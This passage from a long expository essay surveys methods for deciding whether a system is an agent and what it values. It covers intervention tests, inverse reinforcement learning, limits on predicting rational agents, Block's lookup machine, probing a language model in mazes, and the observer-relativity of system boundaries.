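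If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, choosing left gives the mouse a 0.70 chance of getting it, so a mouse that wants cheese should change its policy. It should also change its policy if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, because choosing left is then the better way to end up on the right.

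Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They distinguish each variable, such as where the mouse ends up, from its *mechanism*, the rule for how it depends on other variables. The mechanisms here are the iciness of the floor, the distribution of the cheese and the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and records whether the policy responds.

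A response to the ice could mean that the mouse cares about where it stands, or that it cares about the cheese. To find out which, the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often on both sides. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter also removes the effect of the mouse's choice on where it ends up. If the mouse's policy then stops responding to changes in the cheese, it responded earlier because the choice could affect the outcome. The procedure labels a variable as a decision if its mechanism adapts in this way, and as a utility if a decision's mechanism adapts for the sake of that variable itself.

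The mouse must be able to learn about each change. Kenton and colleagues suggest keeping a change in place over many trials and measuring the mouse's policy once it has settled. If the floor became slippery for only one trial, the mouse would have no chance to adapt, so its failure to adapt would not be evidence that it lacks a goal.

They also prove that the procedure recovers the correct structure, but only under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose optimally after every change and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes. Each agent's decisions must be linked to its own utility. When a human and a robot share a utility, the procedure mistakes them for a single agent.

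The observer also has to choose the variables and know how to measure and change each one. If the cheese isn't among them, an observer following the procedure will conclude that the mouse values its position.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is too cold, making the room colder. By this definition the thermostat alone isn't an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is one, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not, in general, the fixed policy it produces. But Orseau and colleagues think AlphaGo's policy network, which is also fixed, is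 worth describing as an agent.

A fixed policy can still respond to changes in its inputs. A mouse that sees the cheese can follow the single rule "go to the cheese" wherever the cheese is. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's actions but not its policy, so to test whether the policy changes, the experimenter would have to change the ice or make the cheese disgusting. The same problem arises with a language model that reads a description of a new grid world in its prompt.

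Kenton and colleagues argue that the Bayesian test works badly when a system has few possible behaviours, since a single choice between left and right is already too short to compress. They also argue that the test may classify the rock as an agent because it considers only what the system actually does. Both criticisms are fair if the observer has just one record from one environment, but the observer can address them by collecting records from different mazes and multiplying their probabilities together, which the formula allows. In the corridor, one move after the balloon changed places was enough to change the odds from even to 33 to 1.

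### Finding the goal from many environments

If the system is an agent, changing its environment can also reveal what it values. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, gives the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest way to a cell x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another cell, y, a little less, and pass through y when doing so adds no steps. Amin and Singh add walls until x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y instead. If it discounts by a factor of 0.8 per step, y must be worth more than about a fifth of x, since 0.8^7 ≈ 0.21.

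Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose how every action moves the agent between states needs few experiments. The number grows only with the logarithm of d/δ, where d is the number of states and δ is the permitted error in the rewards.

The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other state. The preferred states go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best one is left. A second tournament finds the worst. In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and a lottery between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds of each lottery to find the point at which the agent is indifferent. If it is indifferent between staying and a 30% chance of the best state with a 70% chance of the worst, the state is worth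 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round needs only one environment, which can test all the states at once. With 100 states and an error of at most 0.01, seven rounds for each tournament and seven for the lotteries are enough, or 21 environments in all.

The method identifies everything about the rewards except their scale and zero point, which no experiment can determine. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either.

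Real experimenters can seldom rearrange the world so freely. Amin and Singh also study a 10 by 10 grid in which the experimenter can only add or remove walls. One cell has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. With just one maze, the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings still got some cell's reward wrong by more than 5. When the experimenter can use several mazes, they recommend always picking the maze guaranteed to eliminate the most reward functions that still fit. They prove that this needs at most a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

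The result assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, knows how each one works and has the same rewards throughout. A single mistake in the first round of a tournament could permanently eliminate the best state. The rewards must also be assigned to states, which rules out goals such as "always turn right". If the observer doesn't know how the system plans, an indifferent planner with a reward of zero fits its behaviour in every environment.

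Under these assumptions, the observer could eventually detect a mechanical rule. Only a constant reward for cells makes "go right" the best move in every possible maze. After enough mazes, only that reward would fit a triangle that always goes right, and the observer would have good reason to stop treating the triangle as an agent.

### When even an optimal agent is unpredictable

Moving the balloon is a useful test because the observer knows what a seeker would do next. In many situations an observer wouldn't know this, even if they were certain that the system is an agent and certain of its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how far such predictions can go. They assume that the system has a model of the world and always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer knows the utility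 but can't see the model.

Bellot and colleagues also assume that the system is *grounded*, which means that its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer needs to have seen the effects of all the decisions, including ones the system would rarely choose. Someone then fixes a variable in the environment at some value z, and the system knows this. The system is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision without knowing which of the models that fit the data the system has.

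Suppose a medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Y = 1 means the patient recovers, and Z is blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the system nor the observer can tell which type a patient is. The table shows what happens to each type.

| Patient type | Blood pressure Z | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
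| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the system prefers treatment 1. Now it has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1 for everyone.

Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, because their blood pressure was already at that value. Treatment 1 cures both types, and treatment 0 cures only type 4. The data don't show what either treatment does for the other 60% when Z is 1, so treatment 1 could cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%.

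To rule out treatment 0, the observer would have to show that treatment 1 is better even in the worst case for treatment 1 and the best case for treatment 0. When the system has no other information about the patient, the condition is

P₁(z, Y=1) − [ P₀(z, Y=1) + 1 − P₀(z) ] > 0,

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities under the two treatments. Here the left side is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. To rule out treatment 1, the observer would swap the treatments, which gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both figures are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

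The bounds are as narrow as they can be, because some model reaches each of them. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that agree on everything the observer has seen. In the first, when Z is fixed at 1, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the second, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. An optimal system with the first model would continue with treatment 1, and one with the second would switch to treatment 0.

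Both systems are perfectly rational agents with the same known utility, so neither mistakes nor uncertainty about the goal can explain the difference between them. An observer who expects an agent to keep giving the better treatment could mistake a switch to the other treatment for a malfunction. In the agent-device test, that observer would judge a system less likely to be an agent because it did what its goal required, given its beliefs.

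The formula also shows when prediction is possible. Suppose Z is 1 for 80% of patients, and treatment 1 cures all of these while treatment 0 cures half of them. The left side is then 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. If treatment doesn't affect how often Z has the value z, the condition can hold only if the new situation, Z = z, already occurred in more than half of the cases.

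Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows how, the observer can never rule out any decision. Some information about the new situation helps, but it may not be enough to rule out a decision. For example, if the observer knows only that Z will be 1 for 90% of a new group of older patients, the bounds are −0.55 and −1, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 when the drug fixes Z for everyone.

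Relaxing the assumptions widens the range further. If the system's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total, the bounds drop to −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned its own measure of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure classifies a patient as healthy. The bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82.

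Watching the system in more environments narrows the range, if it is grounded in those too. A trial in which Z is 1 for everyone would settle the question of the second drug directly. Without such a trial, the observer needs to know something about how the variables are connected. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if, once a further variable is known, no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. But the observer can't tell whether that is true from the system's behaviour in the original environment.

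## What evidence from inside the system adds

An observer who could read the medical system's model of the world would know which treatment it was about to choose. Looking inside can therefore answer questions that behaviour leaves open. Philosophers disagree about whether it could also overturn a conclusion that all the behaviour supports, for example by showing that only one of two systems that would respond identically to everything is thinking.

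### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent. He imagined a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers first list every possible conversation of that length in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. It repeats this for each new sentence the interrogator types, matching the whole conversation so far.

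People can type only so much in an hour, so the list is finite and the machine is logically possible. It can reply sensibly to anything, so it would satisfy any purely behavioural definition of intelligence. Yet it only matches strings, and Block considers it obvious that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls *psychologism*. The processing need not be like ours, and Block would count Martians with quite different minds as intelligent. He rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as this machine's string matching.

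Dennett could reject the comparison with a toaster, because he asks only that the intentional stance predict well, and it would predict this machine's replies as well as it predicts a person's. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives a reason to take this position seriously. If a program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a lookup table by working out every reply beforehand. The table would be an optimised version of the program, and it isn't obvious that optimising a program removes its intelligence.

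Dennett could also point out that nobody could build the machine. Block quotes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply for each sequence of the interrogator's remarks would still require 10^750 replies if the interrogator types half of the sentences. Any real system that converses well must therefore produce its replies in some more compact way.

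Block answers that logical possibility is enough to refute a definition, and that anyone who adds "in a compact way" to the definition has accepted that the system's internals matter. This is a good defence against a rival definition, but it is weaker against someone who treats behaviour as evidence, because knowing that the machine fits in a room rules out the lookup table before the conversation starts.

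The Bayesian test would almost certainly classify Block's machine as an agent. Suppose it gives 50 replies, each of which could have been any of 10^15 sentences, and that one sentence in a billion, or a million in all, would be sensible at any given point. A device mixture made up of arbitrary tables gives each reply a probability of 10^−15, because the context is the conversation so far, which never repeats. The goal of replying sensibly gives each of the million sensible sentences a probability of 10^−6, which is a billion times higher. Over 50 replies, the odds for "agent" reach 10^450 to 1.

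A device mixture that contained every program would do much better, since some compact programs can converse. The length of the interpreter would then limit the odds. Either way, the test would give the same verdict for a person who typed the same words, because it uses only the words.

This seems odd, because the machine is literally a table from histories to outputs. The verdict is still correct by the standard that Orseau and colleagues apply to AlphaGo's policy network, since the goal predicts the replies better. But the verdict doesn't show whether the machine works out its replies or repeats someone else's.

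A fuller record of the inputs can sometimes expose a device. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Someone who watches one board would infer that Jones wants to win and plays superbly. Someone with a record of both boards could predict every move with the rule "copy the move from the other board", and would strongly favour the device hypothesis. No such record would expose the lookup machine, because the programmers finished their work before the conversation began.

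### Reading beliefs off internal states

To use evidence from inside a system, an observer needs a hypothesis about what beliefs and goals would look like there. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, propose one for beliefs. They assume that the observer knows all of the system's internal states and how each input changes them. An *interpretation map* assigns each internal state a belief, expressed as probabilities for the possible states of some hidden world. The observer also attributes to the system a model of how that world changes and produces inputs.

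The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system from one internal state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the one you get by updating the old belief on that input with Bayes' rule.

One of their examples is a counter that stores only how many more times it has received one input than another. Suppose the inputs are heads and tails, and the observer assumes that a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them, so the observer can read a count of d as odds of 2^d to 1. A count of 3 means a belief of 8/9. Another head raises the count to 4 and the belief to 16/17, as Bayes' rule requires.

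But the observer could also suppose that the coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time. The same count of 3 then means odds of 27 to 1, or a belief of 27/28. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing about the counter's workings favours one over the other. Virgo and colleagues suggest that facts outside the system, such as what its designer intended, might decide between them. The beliefs also don't have to be true, since the counter has both interpretations even if there is no coin.

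*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the idea to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden and inputs give only clues to it. A system solves the problem if its beliefs pass the consistency test and, in every internal state, its output is the best action given the belief assigned to that state. The rewards are only part of the interpretation, and the system never receives them.

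The example comes from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. The hidden world has two states, and the system's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability of hidden state 1. The system takes action 1 when this number is below 0.1188, and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0.25, so the system takes action 2. In the attributed model, hidden state 1 has a probability of 0.425 after this action. Input 2 then has a probability of 0.1 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2. If the system receives input 2, the probability of hidden state 1 should therefore fall to 0.0425/(0.0425 + 0.345), or about 0.11. The system's own rule also moves its number to about 0.11, which is below 0.1188, so the system switches to action 1.

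Action 1 costs 4 in hidden state 1 and earns 4 in hidden state 2, while action 2 costs nothing in hidden state 1 and earns 3 in hidden state 2. It therefore makes sense to take action 1 only when hidden state 2 is very likely. (Biehl and Virgo list these numbers with the opposite signs, as rewards, but the system's choices would then be the wrong way round.)

Knowing a system's internal states doesn't rule out tailored goals. We can interpret any deterministic system as believing that the hidden world is an exact copy of itself, receiving the same inputs, and as wanting to give the output that belongs to the copy's current state. Under this interpretation, its beliefs update correctly and its outputs are always optimal. This works for both a triangle with a table of reactions and Block's lookup machine, so consistency alone can't support Block's verdict on the machine.

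The test is much too strict for noisy systems. Virgo and colleagues show that, at least for systems with finitely many states, it depends only on which changes of state are possible, not on how probable they are. If every input could move the system from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations assign the same belief to every state. A system that updates perfectly except for a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any other state therefore has no informative interpretation. McGregor and colleagues later called the conditions for a consistent interpretation relatively weak, which is true for deterministic systems. Real systems, however, are noisy and reason approximately, and neither version of the theory covers approximate reasoning.

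### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a language model as it navigated mazes. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The mazes were square grids of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side, ranging from no obstacles to a dense network of corridors. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one move.

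The model did worse as the mazes got larger and the obstacles denser. In the smallest mazes 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% in the largest. Its accuracy fell from 100% in open grids to 67% in the densest ones. On many of the harder mazes it also chose different moves when it started again from the same place.

Arghal and colleagues then rotated, reflected or transposed each maze, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's accuracy across 300 pairs of mazes. They conclude that the model responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. This may be right, but the comparison could miss some biases. If the original mazes had no typical orientation, even a model biased towards moving right would do equally well on average before and after a reflection, because its gains in some mazes would offset its losses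 in others.

In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Less than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key, compared with about half expected from random mistakes, so the attraction was real but modest. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

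Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys open doors even when the maze had no door. An observer who considered only the goal in the prompt would count the moves towards the key as random errors.

### What the probes recovered

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues recorded activity from a middle layer of the network just before the model began to reason. They then trained probes to predict from this activity what each cell of the grid represented: the model's position, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid.

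A probe with one hidden layer correctly classified roughly 70% of cells, and did best on grids of 11 cells a side, at 75.7%. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted signals, got 39.1% on the same grids. Depending on grid size, the better probe found between 83% and 99% of goals and between 72% and 100% of the model's positions, but it also gave these labels to neighbouring cells. The most probable cell for each was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. The probe showed walls less clearly than goals and positions.

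An observer can use such a map to check whether a move that was bad in the real maze was good given what the model seemed to believe. The table compares the model's moves with the best moves in the real maze and on the decoded map.

| Cells a side | Moves that were best in the real maze | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
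| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column shows what the probes add to the behavioural result. Averaged over grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Many of these may be sensible moves by a system that is slightly wrong about where things are, rather than random slips. Unlike capability-adjusted scores, this comparison doesn't need separate tests of each ability.

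However, the real maze predicts the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map at every grid size. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right in the real maze, depending on grid size. A simple explanation is that the exact grid stays in the prompt, where the model can consult it throughout its reasoning. The activity that the probe reads may therefore be only a rough summary and not everything the model "believes".

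Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single position discards the model's uncertainty. When they compared the model's moves with a set of three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. But a larger set makes more moves count as optimal, regardless of the model's beliefs. A Bayesian comparison would penalise the extra candidates, just as it penalises an agent mixture for extra goals.

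Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activity recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using activity from before reasoning and 25% for guessing. With the activity from after reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right only 7% of the time, and it did better with the activity from before. Guessing each move separately would get all five right about once in a thousand tries, but that is an easy standard to beat because a path often continues in the same direction.

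The map also changed during reasoning, with its accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the maze towards the next move. A probe can also miss information that is there. By the end of its reasoning, the model had practically settled on a move, yet the probe got that move wrong a third of the time.

### Whether the model uses what the probes find

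A probe can show that a model's activity contains information, but not that the model acts on it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues used pairs of small mazes that required different moves because the model or the goal was in a different position. They copied activity from the run in one maze into the run in the other, a method called *activation patching*, and checked whether the model's move changed.

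Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, including attempts on the activity that the probes had read. Copying every layer at once changed the move, but only at certain places in the text, such as the description of the grid. In pairs with the same best move, copying never changed the move in 144 attempts, so the method didn't simply break the model.

The experiments leave open whether the particular map that the probe decodes affects what the model does. The failures don't rule this out, because the model may store the same information in several layers and use whichever copies remain. Replacing every layer of activity for the grid description did change the model's moves, but this is weak evidence that it uses the decoded map, since the replacement is close to giving the model a different maze.

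The probes are also better evidence of beliefs than of goals. The prompt marks one cell as the goal, and any system that understood the prompt would need to represent where that cell is, even if it wanted to avoid the cell or only had to describe the maze. The evidence that reaching the cell is the model's goal is still behavioural, since the model usually goes there.

### Goals that are not on the list

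In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard object that probing, like behavioural testing, assumes that someone can list the possible goals and define each one exactly. Winning a tennis match and winning it in under an hour are different goals, and before training a probe, the researcher must decide whether to distinguish them. The map probe's five labels, for example, didn't include a key, so the probe could never have shown that the model was tracking one.

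They raise two further difficulties. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may find cheese without representing cheese.

To support the first of these, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which read a single model's activity while it works and so don't have to recognise a goal in every form it might take. The result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to train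 one goal detector and apply it to unfamiliar systems.

The objection about lists is harder to avoid. Looking inside a system may show that it represents something nobody had thought of, but a probe can only detect what its makers trained it to detect.

### Internal structure as a condition for agency

A more radical suggestion is to stop looking for particular goals and ask whether the system has the right kind of structure to be an agent at all. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, divide systems into three classes:

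- Class I systems have no memory and turn each input directly into an output, as a simple reflex does.
- Class II systems also have internal states, so past inputs affect their responses, but the rule for combining past and present never changes.
- Class III systems change that rule as a result of their own activity.

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not every Class III system is one. Their main argument is that behaviour can mislead, since mimicry can look like agency and bad luck or a paralysed body can hide it. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose because of the cards.

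This condition would support Block's verdict on his machine. The machine remembers the conversation and applies a fixed rule to it, so it belongs in Class II, however sensible its replies. But the condition would also exclude AlphaGo's policy network, which doesn't change as it plays. An observer who accepts the condition would have to give up the idea that a system counts as an agent whenever a goal predicts its behaviour well.

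The boundaries between the classes are not always clear. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though bang-bang control is another name for on/off control. The boundary that matters for agency, between Class II and Class III, has a similar problem. A network that learns from experience seems to belong in Class III because its weights change, but it would belong in Class II if the weights were described as part of its internal state and the learning procedure as a fixed rule that updates them. The condition therefore needs a principled way to separate a system's rule from its state, and knowing every detail of the mechanism doesn't provide one.

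## Whether the verdict describes the system or the observer

Like the condition that Kagan and colleagues propose, the Bayesian test leaves some decisions to the observer. Orseau and colleagues accept this. They subtitled their paper *A Relative Definition of Agency* and call the posterior a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

According to the paper, the verdict is relative to what the observer already knows and to how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of description. It is also relative to where the observer decides the system ends and its surroundings begin. The paper sets this aside by assuming "a clearly identified system" with given inputs and outputs, but outside a grid world the observer must make that decision first.

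### How far a long record helps

Orseau and colleagues expect the bias in the prior to vanish quickly as the trajectory grows. This is true of predictions, because a poor prior adds only a limited amount to a mixture's total loss. But the verdict depends on the odds between the two mixtures, and a longer trajectory changes those odds only while the mixtures predict different moves.

The device and agent mixtures predict different moves when the triangle runs in circles. The device mixture assigns increasing probability to each move, while the agent mixture does no better than guessing, so the gain in log odds for "device" approaches ln 4 per move. After 25 moves, an observer who started with odds of a million to one that the triangle was an agent would favour "device" by about 270 to 1.

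In the straight corridor, when the agent and device mixtures each use a single error rate, they assign the same probability to every sequence of moves. Two observers who start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 for "agent" will therefore still hold those probabilities after a thousand moves.

### What the observer can compute

An observer who can't work out how to reach a goal can't use it to predict what a system will do. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves in chess. If the player always chose from the remaining tenth, each actual move would be ten times as probable as under random guessing, and over 40 moves the advantage would be 10^40 to 1. A beginner watching the game who can't tell good moves from bad ones gets none of this advantage, and might reasonably prefer a crude rule about which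 pieces move most often.

Dennett's more extreme example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer could predict the computer's next move without error by updating every cell through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knew how to read the cells as chess positions could instead look for a good move and predict that the computer would make it, but would occasionally be wrong.

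Describing the system as a chess player saves an enormous amount of work, but that saving matters less the more computing power the observer has. The verdict therefore depends partly on the observer, but it isn't a matter of taste, because a beginner who missed something in 40 moves can learn chess, look at the same moves again and see it.

### Where the system ends

The grid-world experiments also have a boundary problem, because the experimenter chose the triangle's moves. Suppose the experimenter steered it with four keys. If an observer draws the boundary around both the triangle and the experimenter, the system's input is the maze and its output is the moves, as in the published test. For the roundabout path to the blue balloon, the odds are then nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of "agent".

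If the boundary goes around the triangle alone, the key presses are inputs too. A device that reacts only to the key has four contexts. Over 66 moves, its negative log likelihood is at most 27.8, compared with 72.04 for the agent mixture. Although every move is the same as before, the odds are now over 10^19 to 1 for "device".

These two verdicts don't conflict, because they concern different systems. A puppet has no goal of its own even if the puppeteer does. We therefore have to specify what a system includes before we can say whether it is an agent.

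The boundary can also determine whether a system is making a mistake. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns a video game from a shrunken image of the screen. The shrinking could be treated as part of the program or part of its environment. The program behaves identically either way, but the correct values for it to learn differ.

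In Jiang's smallest example, two equally common situations give rewards of 1 and 0, but the learner can't tell them apart, so it estimates a reward of 0.5. If this limitation is treated as part of the learner, the estimate is wrong in both situations. If it is treated as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the estimate is exactly right. A standard theorem guarantees a reward of 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first. Jiang proposes stating theorems using only quantities that don't depend on where the boundary between learner and environment is drawn.

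### The gas that wants to shrink

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that whether the same physics shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what the observer counts as the agent. Samengo starts from the flexibility of goal-directed things, such as a self-driving car that can reach the same car park from anywhere. Many starting states lead to a few final ones, so the system's *entropy*, roughly the information needed to specify its state, goes down. A single trip isn't enough to show this, because a car without a goal also ends up somewhere.

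The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the starting state can't disappear. It has to move to something outside the system. Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that operates a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left.

Suppose there are 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side. Specifying each one's side takes 100 bits at the start and none at the end, when all are on the left. An observer who counts only the gas as the system can say that the gas "wants" to shrink, and will predict its behaviour well. But the demon has recorded where each molecule came from, so its memory has gained the 100 bits that the gas lost. For an observer who includes the demon in the system, entropy stays constant and there is no goal to ascribe.

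Samengo compares observers to tailors, who cut agents out of the world. We see a plant as growing each year because we count the new growth as the plant and leave out the dead leaves. Samengo concludes from this that purposeful agents are mental constructs of observers.

That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The observer chooses the system's boundary but not what happens inside it. Once the observer defines the system as the gas, its entropy falls regardless of who is watching, and it wouldn't fall without a demon. Samengo allows for some of this, writing that the "merits are shared" between observers and the world. If the demon worked only some of the time, the claim that the gas wants to shrink would fail whenever the demon stopped, and the observer would need a better model.

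Samengo also holds that a goal can be ascribed whenever a system's entropy falls, but this criterion is too broad. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its entropy falls as the information about where it started passes into the bowl and the air as heat. Yet the rule "it rolls downhill and friction slows it" predicts the marble's path better than the goal "it wants to be at the bottom". Samengo does add that observers ascribe purpose only when the source of order isn't evident or is too demanding to represent. A fall in entropy therefore identifies systems that might have a goal, and an observer still has to check whether the goal predicts their behaviour better than a rule does.

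When physicists say that compressing a gas heats it, they similarly leave out whatever caused someone to compress it. *Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that the notion of agency always depends on disregarding some physical links in this way.

Other researchers have looked for a boundary that doesn't depend on the observer. One candidate is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. Given the values of these variables, the outside gives no further information about the inside. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) argues that drawing metaphysical conclusions from such blankets requires additional philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics can't supply. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) object that living systems interact with their surroundings so pervasively that they rarely have such blankets. *Toward a Physical Theory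 of Intelligence* (2026) proposes choosing the boundary and internal description that together maximise its measures of intelligence and consciousness, but still calls this a modelling decision.

### Looking for preferences in a world of cells

Another way to avoid choosing a boundary is to consider every possible one. Oesterheld (2015) does this in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* to formalize the ethical view that we should satisfy the preferences of everyone who has them. Earlier formal versions of this view start with a list of agents and their utility functions, but a physical description of the world doesn't include one.

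Oesterheld's world consists only of a set of cells, a finite set of states that each cell can be in, and a function that turns each state of the world into the next. The Game of Life is one such world. A *structure* is any finite set of cells together with their values at one time step. A utility function u scores entire histories of the world. The probability that u is the goal of a structure *str* that exists at step i is

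P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i).

The likelihood P(str@i | u) is the probability that an imaginary, approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put that structure there. Oesterheld follows Dennett in treating a thing's goal as the purpose for which someone might have selected it. The prior P(u) favours utility functions with short descriptions, as Solomonoff's does. P(str@i) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all utility functions.

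In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of cells that are all on, with everything around it off, never changes. Let u be 1 if those four cells are on at every later step and 0 otherwise. Of the 16 ways to set the four cells, five give u = 1: the block itself and the four arrangements with one cell off, which fill in at the next step. A rational chooser with this goal would pick the block with probability 1/5, while one with a constant utility function would pick it with probability 1/16.

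The evidence therefore favours the goal by only 3.2 to 1. If the goal takes ten more bits to describe than the constant function, the overall odds are 320 to 1 in favour of the constant function. Oesterheld relies on this penalty for longer descriptions to handle meaningless structures, which should be assigned no preferences. Constant utility functions play the same role as the device hypothesis in the agent-device test, but they don't describe what the structure does mechanically.

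For each structure, the formula assigns a probability to every utility function. Oesterheld uses these probabilities to average the scores that the utility functions give to the world's history, and calls the result the structure's welfare. A preference utilitarian should maximise the sum of this welfare over all structures at all time steps.

Nobody can calculate this total. The prior is incomputable, and applying the formula to the real world would require complete information about every particle. The sums are infinite, so they may diverge or depend on the order of addition. Oesterheld acknowledges that the priors are ultimately subjective, and that the likelihood requires an agreed theory of rational choice, which philosophers don't have. Different structures' utilities also have no natural common unit, since doubling a utility function leaves the preferences unchanged but doubles their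 weight in the total.

Including every structure removes the choice of boundary but counts the same things many times. An animal made of n cells contains 2^n − 1 structures, many of which differ from the whole by only a few cells. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because the total is incomputable.

### Four conditions, each relative to a frame

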